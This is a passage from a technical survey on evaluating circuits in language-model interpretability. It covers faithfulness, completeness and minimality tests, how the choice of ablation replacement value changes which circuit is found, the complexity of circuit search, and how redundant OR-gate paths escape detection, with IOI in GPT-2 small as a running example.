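Yu and colleagues object that nobody can compute the score for all subsets and that a random sample is an unreliable substitute. They instead use the removal test, which ablates the whole circuit at once and so takes one evaluation instead of millions.

A common version rescales the result. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* defines completeness as

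$$\frac{F(M\setminus C)-F(\varnothing)}{F(M)-F(\varnothing)} ,$$

where $F(\varnothing)$ is the score with everything ablated. If the intact model scores 3.5, the fully ablated one 0 and the model without the circuit 0.7, completeness is 0.2. A perfect circuit scores 0, so a *lower* completeness is better. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for instance, reports a circuit of 11 neurons with a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.2, meaning that about a fifth of the behaviour survived without it. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) turns the scale round with a score called "kill", which reaches 1 when removing the circuit does as much damage as patching all the candidate units. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes faithfulness plus completeness after removal as the standard protocol.

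The removal test is a special case of the knockout test. If $K$ is the whole circuit, then $C\setminus K$ is empty and the incompleteness score becomes $|F(\varnothing)-F(M\setminus C)|$, which is the removal test's comparison before rescaling. Faithfulness is the case where $K$ is empty. A researcher who reports faithfulness and the removal test has therefore tested only the two extreme choices of $K$, out of 67 million possible sets for a 26-head circuit.

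### A circuit that passes one test and fails the other

Suppose a model has three units, $s$, $a$ and $b$, each with the value 1, and its output is

$$s\times\min(1,\,a+b) .$$

Ablating a unit sets it to 0. The model needs $s$ and at least one of $a$ and $b$. Take $\{s,a\}$ as the circuit, so that $b$ is missing, and try every possible $K$:

| Units ablated ($K$) | Circuit $\{s,a\}$ | Full model | Gap |
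|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $s$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $s$ and $a$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit is perfectly faithful (first row) and passes the removal test (last row), because $b$ has no effect without $s$. But knocking out $a$ alone gives 0 in the circuit and 1 in the model, so the circuit is incomplete.

Whether $b$ ought to be in the circuit depends on what "uses" means. In this example $b$ is always active and redundant, but the table would be the same if $b$ were silent until someone ablated $a$. The knockout definition therefore requires a complete circuit to include dormant backups as well as working duplicates. Niels and Iván, two participants in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme who analysed the IOI paper's criteria on the forum LessWrong, regard this as a design decision that is arguable either way. Someone who wants to describe the computation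 on ordinary inputs can arguably ignore a silent backup, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to delete an ability.

Even the full knockout definition can miss active units, because it only ablates units inside the circuit. Suppose the output is $a+p-q$, where $p$ pushes the output towards the right answer and $q$ pushes it away by the same amount. The circuit $\{a\}$ matches the model for every $K$, since $p$ and $q$ are never ablated in the model and always cancel, so $\{a\}$ counts as complete without them.

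### How easy the removal test is to pass

In the three-unit example, $s$ on its own passes the removal test, since the other two units score 0 without it. Any set that contains an indispensable unit also passes. In GPT-2 small, for example, Wang and colleagues found that ablating the first MLP block by itself reverses the sign of the logit difference on IOI. A "circuit" made of that one block would pass, because the model can't do the task without it, though nobody would call it the mechanism for IOI. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out more generally that when several inputs are all necessary (an AND gate), the smallest set that passes needs only one of them.

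The usual remedy is to require faithfulness too, which rules out $s$ alone but not $\{s,a\}$. Requiring both still doesn't single out one circuit, since Chen, Jin and colleagues found pairs of largely separate IOI circuits that pass both tests. The removal test may also add little to faithfulness in practice. *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for circuits behind a model's answers to particular prompts, compared several discovery methods. The circuits differed in how well they reproduced the model, but what remained after removing them was uniformly unfaithful, so the removal test couldn't help to choose between them.

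*Slaying the Hydra* deals with part of this problem by removing the same circuit while the model does its other tasks. If those fail as well, the circuit probably contains something general, like the first MLP block, and the damage is weak evidence about the task in question.

Yu and colleagues count low accuracy after the circuit is removed as success, including DiscoGP's 21% on grammatical agreement. But guessing between two word forms would give 50%, so a model that scores 21% still contains information about the right form, even though it usually picks the wrong one.

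*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) avoids this by testing for statistical independence. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score on that prompt. The test measures the dependence between the two sets of scores and compares it with the dependence found after random shuffling. Two circuits built into models by hand passed, as did a circuit for continuing repeated text. The circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and Python documentation failed, so the rest of the model still held some information relevant to each task.

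Another substitute is to check how much of a hand-found circuit an automated search recovers. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that different combinations of search method and metric find different subsets of the known heads on IOI, and none finds them all. This is useful evidence of omissions, but the greedy results show that the hand-found circuit is itself incomplete. Hanna and colleagues also argue that a good measure of completeness shouldn't need a known answer.

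### What "minimal" can mean

The full model always passes the knockout test, because it matches itself whichever units are knocked out. Completeness alone therefore can't rule out unnecessary units, so Wang and colleagues' third criterion, minimality, requires that a circuit have none.

The obvious rule would be that dropping any unit must hurt. But this conflicts with completeness whenever the model has spare parts. In the three-unit model, the complete circuit is $\{s,a,b\}$, and dropping $b$ changes nothing because $a$ is still there. Wang and colleagues therefore allow some other units to be absent first. A unit $v$ earns its place if there is a set $K$ of other circuit units for which

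$$\big|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)\big|$$

is large. For $v=b$, choose $K=\{a\}$. The circuit without $a$ scores 1, and without both it scores 0, so $b$ belongs.

All 26 heads in the IOI circuit passed, but the test was lenient, because with some freedom to choose $K$ it's not hard to find a small effect for many heads. Two of the backup name movers, 9.0 and 11.9, qualified only after Wang and colleagues had ablated all the name movers and negative name movers. Even then, the two heads changed the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41, which is just over 1% of the model's normal 3.56.

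Shi and colleagues test single edges without searching for $K$. They add a random path to the circuit, which they assume is useless, and measure how much the score changes when they drop one of the added edges. Dropping a real edge should change the score more. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits failed this test. In two of the circuits studied, dropping 20% of the edges had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model. By the argument above, some of those edges may be redundant rather than irrelevant, and the test doesn't distinguish the two.

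Even for a circuit that only has to be faithful, "no single unit can be dropped" is much weaker than "smallest possible". Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate four grades, with one toy network as the example. It has two input bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six units:

$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=0 .$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means exclusive or, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Combining all six units this way gives $x_2$, because the duplicates cancel. A faithful circuit must also output $x_2$.

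| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Dropping at least one particular unit breaks the circuit | $\{v_1,v_2,v_3,v_4,v_5\}$ |
| Locally minimal | Dropping any single unit breaks it | $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$ |
| Subset-minimal | Dropping any unit or group of units breaks it | $\{v_2,v_4\}$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer units | $\{v_1\}$ |

In $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$, the units $v_2$ and $v_3$ cancel, so removing both leaves the output unchanged, while removing only one of them changes it. Neither unit can be removed from $\{v_2,v_4\}$, since neither gives $x_2$ alone, but $v_1$ gives $x_2$ by itself.

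### How hard these circuits are to find

Circuits that meet the weaker grades take relatively little computation to find. The search for a quasi-minimal circuit puts all the units in order and ablates the first half. If the model still works, the search ablates more units, and if not, it ablates fewer. Repeated halving leads to a point where ablating one more unit breaks the behaviour. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, this takes about 15 tests. Finding a locally minimal circuit requires going through the remaining units repeatedly until none can be removed. The number of tests grows with the square of the number of units, so the worst case for GPT-2 small is hundreds of millions of tests, which is still far fewer than the number of possible circuits.

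*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyzes how hard it is to find circuits, including the smallest one, in multilayer perceptrons. It treats single neurons as the units and replaces ablated neurons' values with zeros. Many of these search problems are NP-complete. A proposed answer is quick to check, but no known algorithm always finds one in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

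| What to find | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A faithful circuit of at most $u$ neurons | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| A subset-minimal circuit of at most $u$ neurons | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A subset-minimal circuit of any size | Open | Open |
| A quasi-minimal circuit of any size | Polynomial time | Open |
| At most $u$ neurons whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
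| At most $u$ neurons that overlap with every faithful circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The class $\Sigma_2^p$ is thought to be harder than NP, because even checking a proposed circuit means considering every possible input. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can even guarantee finding a faithful circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. The problem remains hard in shallow networks.

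The fifth row concerns removal. Running the removal test on a given circuit is trivial, but finding a small set of neurons that passes it is hard. Adolfi and colleagues also studied the problem of verifying that no set of up to $k$ neurons from a chosen group changes the output when ablated, which is close to the knockout definition. This problem is also intractable in general, though manageable when the group is small.

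These are worst-case results, and trained networks could have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues doubt this because current methods perform unevenly. They note that ACDC is unlikely to solve the hard versions because it runs in polynomial time, but that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. A quasi-minimal circuit contains at least one unit that matters and may also include any number of units that don't. Hadad and colleagues have algorithms that find provably minimal circuits, tested on small vision models. The table applies directly to searches over neurons, including those in a transformer's MLP blocks, and less directly to searches over 144 attention heads.

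### Odd circuits that pass

Niels and Iván constructed small cases in which the IOI paper's three criteria give strange results. In one, a unit $A$ does the task perfectly, a second unit always outputs −1, and a third always outputs +1. The model adds the three outputs, so the constants cancel. Ablating a unit sets its output to zero.

The circuit $\{A,-1,+1\}$ is faithful, complete and minimal, since removing either constant leaves the other uncancelled and makes the sum wrong. But $\{A\}$ is also faithful, complete and minimal, and it is a third of the size. The minimality criterion only tests adding back or removing one unit at a time, so it misses that both constants can be removed together. The circuit $\{A,+1\}$ fails at the task and therefore counts as incomplete, yet removing the +1 is one way to make it complete.

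The verdicts also depend on how the researcher divides the model into units, even when the arithmetic stays the same. If the two constants form a single unit that always outputs 0, dropping it changes nothing, so the full model is no longer minimal. Splitting that unit into −1 and +1 makes the full model minimal again. Adding a third unit that sums the two constants before they reach the output makes it non-minimal, because removing that unit changes nothing.

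This makes minimality scores hard to compare between a circuit of heads and a circuit of edges or neurons, even in the same model. However, the example relies on setting ablated units to zero. Under mean ablation, a unit that always outputs +1 would still output +1, so removing it from the circuit would change nothing, and $\{A,-1,+1\}$ would correctly fail the minimality test.

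## How the replacement value changes the circuit

Trained models, like Niels and Iván's example, have units whose output barely changes within a task. Whether a search keeps these units depends on the replacement value, so that value partly determines what the circuit has to do.

### What each value removes

Suppose a model completes Mary-and-John sentences with two units. Unit $t$ is 1 when the next word should be a name and 0 otherwise. Unit $m$ is 1 when the right name is "Mary", −1 when it is "John", and 0 when the text favours neither. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is $t\times m$. On IOI prompts $t$ is always 1, while $m$ is 1 on half of them and −1 on the other half. The intact model scores 1 on a "Mary" prompt. Ablating one unit gives these scores:

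| Replacement value | Score without $t$ | Score without $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean over ordinary text | Near 0 | 0 |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 1 | 0 |
| Value from a prompt with three unrelated names | 1 | 0 |
| Value from a random IOI prompt | 1 | 1 or −1 |
| Constant fitted to IOI prompts | 1 | 0 |

Only the first two replacement values show that the model needs $t$. The others come from prompts where the next word is always a name, so they leave $t$ at 1, and a search would drop $t$ from the circuit. All the values remove the information in $m$, but the value from a random IOI prompt also adds new information, which is wrong half the time.

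Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, conclude that the task can't be separated from the ablation method. They recommend zeros for a circuit that includes the decision to output a name, and means for a circuit that only picks the name after that decision. But the second row of the table shows that a mean preserves the decision only if it comes from prompts that call for a name.

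Replacing a component's output with zeros removes its average value, which later components rely on as a constant offset. The component can then look necessary just because the rest of the model breaks without that average.

Miller and colleagues showed that the replacement value can change the circuit, using a tiny transformer whose weights come from a compiled program, so the correct circuit is known. At each position the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w" it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. The only useful information on one edge is the position of each token. The third token is third in every prompt, so replacing the edge's value with one from another prompt preserves this information, while replacing it with zero destroys it. The edge is therefore part of the circuit under zero ablation but not when the replacement comes from another prompt.

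Conmy and colleagues counted that edge as part of the true circuit, but their search methods used replacement values from other prompts, which gave no reason to keep it. Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuit to match the ablation and adapted all three methods to work on edges. The methods then recovered the circuit perfectly. The apparent incompleteness came partly from using one replacement value to define the true circuit and another to search for it.

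Mean ablation can preserve much more than positional information. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) looked for the neurons behind ten string operations, such as copying and reversing, in a 58-million-parameter transformer. In their main experiments, they replaced ablated neurons with their mean activations over prompts that all named the same operation. These means could therefore still carry information about which operation to perform, and a circuit for reversing might work without including the neurons that detect the word "reverse".

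### The 87% figure for IOI

To get the 87% figure for their IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced heads outside it with means over about seven prompts per sentence template. They also ablated the circuit's own heads at token positions where the circuit doesn't use them. Miller and colleagues changed these details one at a time:

- **Edges instead of heads.** The score rose substantially. With edges ablated at the specified positions, the median was well over 100%.
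- **Values from single prompts instead of means.** The score fell. The difference was statistically significant for heads but not for edges.
- **All token positions instead of the specified ones.** The score fell consistently.
- **More prompts in the mean.** The score rose steadily, perhaps because a mean over a few prompts still carries traces of particular names.
- **Order of the names.** The score was higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence.

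Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but their test kept every connection between the circuit's heads, including those outside the circuit. Ablating these extra connections is a stricter test of the proposed circuit, yet with the same heads it raised the score from slightly below 100% to above 100%. As with the high CPR scores on the MIB leaderboard, a score above 100% suggests that the circuit lacks connections that weaken the model's preference for the right answer.

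The score also depends on whether the percentage is calculated before or after averaging over prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, their method gives $4/4.5$, or 89%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Miller and colleagues found substantially higher scores with the second method. The middle half of the per-prompt scores spanned up to about 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. An average near 87% can therefore come from a circuit that matches the model on few individual prompts.

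They found similar problems in two other circuits. The Docstring circuit fills in the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, in a four-layer model without MLP blocks. When edges were ablated, this circuit scored much higher with means as the replacement values than with values from other prompts. Restricting it to the token positions its discoverers specified lowered its score considerably, so it probably depends on computation at other positions.

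The Sports Players circuit recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball, in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Replacing everything in the model with mean values leaves about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Replacing everything with values from a prompt about another athlete leaves 0%, because the other athlete always plays a different sport and the model names that sport. The circuit also scored 0% when the rest of the model was replaced with these values, but it scored much better with means. The original work aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a whole circuit, so this result doesn't refute it. But the result does show that a circuit can score 0% and still carry useful information, because the replacement values can push the model toward the other athlete's sport.

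These results are from 2024 and concern small, old models, but they affect how to read later comparisons between automated and hand-found circuits. If the two circuits were found with different replacement values, some parts "missing" from the automated one may have had little effect when ablated with the value the algorithm used. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination of replacement value, unit, token positions and other settings.

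### Fitting the replacement value

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, let an optimiser choose the value. To ablate a component $A$, they replace its output with the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,M_A(x,a)\big)\Big].$$

$M(x)$ is the intact model's output on prompt $x$, and $M_A(x,a)$ is its output when $A$ is set to $a$. There is no formula for $a^*$, so the method starts from $A$'s mean value over the task's prompts and improves it by gradient descent.

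They argue that an ablation can do two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information that the model needs. Spoofing inserts information that is false or that conflicts with what the rest of the model has computed. Suppose a model must tell two equally common inputs apart and relies entirely on one component to do so. If the component's information is removed, a well-calibrated model assigns each answer a probability of 50%, and the KL divergence of $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ measures what the component contributed. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the model assigns the correct answer a probability of 0, and the divergence is infinite and no longer measures that contribution.

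A fitted constant gives the lowest loss of any replacement that doesn't depend on the current prompt. Zero and the mean are both constants that the fitting could have produced. A value from a randomly drawn prompt is a random constant, so its average loss can't be lower than that of the best constant. Since the fitted constant also carries no information about the current prompt, Li and Janson attribute all the extra loss from the other replacements to spoofing.

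Judged by the loss with a fitted constant, most of the damage that earlier methods recorded was spoofing. For the median component of GPT-2 small on IOI, that loss was 11% of the loss with zeros, 33% of the loss with means, and 18% of the loss with values from random IOI prompts, but 89% of the loss with values from matched prompts containing unrelated names. The component ranking from zeros had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking from matched prompts, compared with 0.83 for means and 0.91 for fitted constants.

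The replacement value also had a large effect on circuit loss. At 1,000 edges, the best IOI circuit with fitted constants had 32% less loss than the best with matched prompts, 62% less than with means, and 88% less than with random IOI prompts. The gaps were wider for smaller circuits. ACDC and EAP can't optimise for fitted constants, because the best constants change with every candidate circuit, so Li and Janson trained the edge masks and the constants together. Their method also improved results without fitted constants. With matched prompts, it found a 385-edge circuit 52% smaller than the smallest ACDC circuit of similar loss.

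Fitted constants also made the hand-found circuits look better. With these constants, the best IOI circuit of the same size had 29% less loss than the hand-found one, whereas with the other replacement values, circuits with fewer edges than the hand-found one had 84–85% less loss. Li and Janson count this in favour of fitting, since people who studied the model closely had presumably found the important parts. That is reasonable, but Wang and colleagues' knockout tests showed that their circuit was incomplete, so a measure on which it scores close to optimal may be too lenient.

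Fitting the constant is the most lenient choice by design. The constant is the same for every prompt but can depend on the task. In the two-unit model, fitting sets $t$ to 1, so the circuit doesn't have to compute that the next token should be a name. With a fitted constant for every component, the constants can supply a lot of this general information, and they can take values that no real prompt produces.

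Li and Janson acknowledge that fitted constants might activate mechanisms the model wasn't using. They think this is unlikely on complex tasks, because keeping many dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. Yet GPT-2 small has eight backup name movers for IOI, a task they tested. A low loss with fitted constants shows that the remaining edges can do the task when the constants are well chosen, but not that the model normally does it that way.

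### Choosing between circuits of the same size

A researcher with several candidate circuits usually prefers the most faithful one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked how often that choice is wrong. They used four tasks with circuits found by hand (IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and acronym completion in GPT-2 small) and ten small models with built-in circuits. They compared only circuits with the same number of edges (or heads, for acronyms), so size could not explain the result.

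They gave each circuit $S$ two scores. The first, $F_a(S)$, is faithfulness with replacement value $a$. They measured it as the negative KL divergence from the intact model on 100 prompts, so higher is better.

The second, $Q(S)$, is the share of answers on 100 other prompts that match the intact model's answers, mistakes included. (For Greater-Than, it is the share of predicted years that are late enough.) To calculate $Q$, they always used resampling, which replaces everything outside the circuit with values from other prompts. Faithfulness misranks a better circuit $B$ and a worse circuit $W$ if

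$$Q(B)>Q(W)\quad\text{but}\quad F_a(W)>F_a(B).$$

They first made candidates by swapping edges in and out of the known circuits, so that no search algorithm was involved. They then ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and an edge version of subnetwork probing, each 30 times per task, and compared circuits that the same method had found. These are the shares of pairs that faithfulness misranked on the four tasks with hand-found circuits:

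| Pairs compared | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited circuits, IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Edited circuits, Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Edited circuits, Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Edited circuits, acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| Found by EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| Found by EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| Found by ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
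| Found by edge subnetwork probing | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

When zeros were the replacement value on the Greater-Than task, the worse of two edited circuits had the higher faithfulness score more than half the time. In those cases, it was worse by 26 percentage points on average. For circuits the algorithms found, this error was less common with zeros, occurring between 20% and 46% of the time depending on the method.

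Zero ablation is not always the worst choice. On IOI, mean ablation misranked more edited pairs than zero ablation when the metric was KL divergence. With logit difference, mean ablation misranked 8% of the same pairs and zero ablation misranked 79%. Resampling misranked pairs under both metrics, with error rates across all the discovered pairs on the four tasks of 16.4% for logit difference and 18.0% for KL divergence.

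### What the misrankings show

Geng and colleagues attribute the replacement value's effect on the circuit to what they call context distortion. The parts that remain in a circuit still receive input from the replaced parts, so they operate under conditions that never occur in the intact model. A circuit can score well because it works under these conditions rather than because it matches the original computation.

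The evidence is less clear than the percentages suggest, because $Q$, the standard for "better", also comes from a model in which most signals are replacements. Faithfulness with zeros and $Q$ use different replacements, so the circuit has to do something different in each measurement. The 53.4% shows how strongly zeros and resampling disagree about Greater-Than circuits, but not that resampling is right. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that $Q$ measures matching answers and doesn't establish whether a circuit is the model's actual mechanism.

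Comparisons with the built-in circuits avoid part of this objection because the intended mechanism is known. In one of the ten small models, when faithfulness was measured with zeros as the replacement value, an edited circuit scored higher than the built-in one in 72% of comparisons. These higher-scoring edited circuits were on average 61 points worse on $Q$. This is good evidence against relying on zeros alone, although zeros may also remove constants that the built-in circuit normally receives from the rest of the model.

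Under resampling, faithfulness and $Q$ use the same kind of replacement, so a difference in replacement value can't explain why they disagree in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. But faithfulness is measured by KL divergence, which changes with any shift in probability, while $Q$ changes only when the answer does. They also use different prompts, and most of the misranked circuits were nearly tied, with a median gap in $Q$ of 0.67 points. With 100 prompts and three replacements for each, that is two answers out of 300 on a task with one answer per prompt. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs differed by 5 points or more, compared with 506 of 2,192 when the replacement was zero. Some of the misrankings under resampling are therefore probably noise, and most would matter little to a researcher.

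To test their explanation, Geng and colleagues took 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored some of the intact model's signals. They left both circuits unchanged and restored only connections outside them, in groups that fed the same component. They started with 80% of the groups and went down to 5%, trying ten random selections at each level. A selection counted as a success if the better circuit then ranked higher on faithfulness for both the original and the held-out prompts.

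This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that came from resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough. The median successful selection at that level restored 17 connections into a single component. A few inputs can therefore determine which of two circuits looks more faithful.

The 96 can't be read as a success rate for misrankings in general, because Geng and colleagues chose pairs that differed by at least 0.5 points and that faithfulness misranked on both sets of prompts, and they spread the cases across tasks, methods and replacement values. More importantly, they ran no matched controls. They could have applied the same restorations to correctly ranked pairs to see how many would flip the wrong way. Each case had up to 50 attempts. Ten attempts at the 80% level reversed 92 rankings, but ten attempts that each had an independent 22% chance of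 flipping a ranking would reverse about as many. The rankings could still flip easily in both directions, since the held-out prompts only rule out selections that fail on new sentences. The experiment shows that the replaced signals affect the choice, but not that they explain most of the wrong choices.

### How a replacement hides a missing part

If the replacement value has the same effect as a part's normal output, the search can leave that part out without reducing faithfulness. The completeness tests can miss the omission because they also use replacement values. Suppose the circuit in the two-unit model is $\{m\}$ and the replacement values are means over IOI prompts. Ablating everything outside the circuit sets $t$ to 1, its normal value, so the circuit is perfectly faithful. Removing $m$ from the full model gives 0, so the circuit passes the removal test. It also passes the full knockout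 test, because the circuit and model match whether or not $m$ is present. Yet the model needs $t$ to detect that a name is due. Replacing the means with zeros exposes the omission, because the circuit then scores 0 while the model scores 1.

More knockouts with the same means would not find $t$. The practical remedy is to repeat the search and tests with another replacement value and examine the parts that are kept with only one of the two values. Such a part may carry information that is constant across the task, like $t$, or it may be kept only because the new value disrupts the rest of the model, as zeros often do. Geng and colleagues suggest that future methods should represent the inputs a circuit depends on and test whether the sources of those inputs belong in the circuit.

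Replacing a unit's value with zero or its mean tends to hide duplicated parts of a circuit, which a misleading replacement can reveal. Suppose two units, $a$ and $b$, are both 1 on a "Mary" prompt and −1 on a "John" prompt, and the model answers according to the sign of $a+b$. Setting $b$ to zero on a "Mary" prompt leaves a sum of 1 and the right answer, so $b$ looks unnecessary. Giving $b$ its value from a "John" prompt makes the sum 0, and the model no longer favours either name. This replacement is spoofing in Li and Janson's sense, but it correctly shows that $b$ affects the answer.

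## Parallel paths that each suffice

A search that tests units one at a time can miss both $a$ and $b$ in the last example, even though both are active in the intact model. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this problem comes from the theory of causation that circuit discovery relies on.

### Causes that ablation misses

Ablation follows the counterfactual theory of causation, which the philosopher David Lewis formalised in 1973. An event $E$ depends causally on $C$ if $E$ would happen with $C$ but not without it. Mueller shows where this test fails with a standard example of what philosophers call overdetermination. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock is enough to shatter it. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so by Lewis's test neither throw caused the break.

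In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock hits first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had not. Mueller counts backup heads as an example, since they act only after an ablation. Preemption is easier to investigate than overdetermination, because a researcher can ablate a known cause and see which components then start to affect the output. With overdetermination, there may be no known cause to start from.

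Some later definitions of causation allow several changes at once. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses one by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, which tests a set of events by changing them together while holding chosen others at their actual values. Removing both throws leaves the bottle whole, so the two throws together pass the test. For a transformer, this means ablating groups of edges. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that overdetermination is no obstacle in principle, because researchers can rerun a model on the same input as often as they like under different controls. In practice, the number of runs is the obstacle, since GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges.

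Mueller argues that missing even a few causes could be a problem, because models may encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, which would make the omissions systematic. But he concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same output, their effects usually add up, so ablating any one of them does some visible damage.

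### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen et al.) describes these cases as logic gates. A gate consists of a receiver $B$ and two or more senders $A_1, A_2, \dots$ with edges into $B$. Each sender counts as 1 if its edge is intact and 0 if that edge is ablated. The type of gate depends on how $B$'s effect on the output changes as these edges are ablated. The numbers below come from one gate of each type in GPT-2 small, with the effect measured in KL divergence.

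| Gate | Rule | Both edges intact | One edge intact | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | $B$ needs every sender | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0 |
| OR | $B$ needs at least one sender | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 |
| ADDER | Each sender adds its own share | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0 |

The OR gate comes close to the example Mueller lacked. Either edge alone preserves nearly the whole effect, and ablating both removes it. However, the results would be the same if one edge were a backup that became active only after the other was ablated, so they don't show that both edges were active before the ablation.

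### One toy circuit, noised and denoised

Chen and colleagues illustrate the gates with a circuit of six edges:

$$B_1=A_1\wedge A_2,\qquad B_2=A_3\vee A_4,\qquad C=B_1+B_2 .$$

On the clean prompt all four $A$ units are 1, so $B_1$ and $B_2$ are 1 and $C$ is 2. On the corrupted prompt everything is 0. The table shows the value of $C$ after changing a single edge.

| Edge | Noised in the clean run ($C$ starts at 2) | Denoised in the corrupted run ($C$ starts at 0) |
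|---|---|---|
| $A_1\to B_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| $A_2\to B_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| $A_3\to B_2$ | 2 | 1 |
| $A_4\to B_2$ | 2 | 1 |
| $B_1\to C$ | 1 | 1 |
| $B_2\to C$ | 1 | 1 |

Noising reveals both inputs of the AND gate, because losing either one switches $B_1$ off. It reveals neither input of the OR gate, because when one is lost, the other keeps $B_2$ on. Denoising does the reverse. Restoring $A_3$ alone switches $B_2$ on, but restoring $A_1$ alone leaves $B_1$ off because $A_2$ is still corrupted. Noising and denoising both reveal the inputs of the ADDER gate. Heimersheim and Nanda had already made this argument for single AND and OR gates. Most circuit searches use noising, so they miss edges into OR gates.

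A circuit can omit either $A_3$ or $A_4$ and remain perfectly faithful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves that preferring small circuits can't settle which one to keep. Its example has an input $X$ that is 0 or 1, two units $A$ and $B$ that both copy it, and an output $Y=A\vee B$. The circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A,B\}$ all give the right output, and the smallest are $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$. Swapping the two units changes nothing in the model, so no rule that treats them alike can select one over the other.

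Extra interventions can identify the complete circuit. If a researcher sets $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0, the model outputs 1, but the circuit $\{B\}$ outputs 0 because it excludes $A$. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out $\{A\}$ in the same way, which leaves only $\{A,B\}$. These interventions are a form of denoising, since they insert the value a unit would have on the other input. The proof works because the two paths are known in advance. In a large network, where a path may be redundant only in some contexts, finding the right interventions is an open problem.

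Chen and colleagues also derive a rule that the smallest circuit passing the removal test needs every OR edge, every ADDER edge and one edge from each AND gate. The rule works for a single gate connected directly to the output, an assumption stated in an earlier version of the paper, but not for their own toy circuit. Removing only $B_1\to C$ and $B_2\to C$ brings $C$ to 0, so those two edges pass the removal test without any of the OR inputs.

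### How a search picks a branch

A greedy search such as ACDC might test $A_3$ first when it reaches the OR gate. Removing $A_3$ changes nothing, so the search drops it for good. With $A_3$ gone, removing $A_4$ turns $B_2$ off and lowers $C$ from 2 to 1, so the search keeps $A_4$. If it had tested $A_4$ first, it would have kept $A_3$ instead.

Which head ACDC keeps can therefore depend on how the heads are numbered. By default, Conmy and colleagues had ACDC test later layers first and, within a layer, higher-numbered heads first. If heads 5.5 and 5.8 formed an exact OR gate, ACDC would drop 5.8 and keep 5.5. In one of their experiments, on how a two-layer model continues repeated text, testing lower-numbered heads first gave better circuits.

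Gradient scores can miss both branches. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer with two heads whose outputs, $x$ and $y$, combine as

$$1-\max(0,\;1-x-y).$$

In the intact model both outputs are 1, and a slight change in either has no effect, so both heads wrongly get a score of zero. A gradient-based method for ranking heads kept neither. ACDC kept one, and subnetwork probing kept one along with several nodes it didn't need. When Chen and colleagues ran a similar test, EAP found neither branch, while ACDC and Edge Pruning each found one. The starting values of the masks determined which branch Edge Pruning found.

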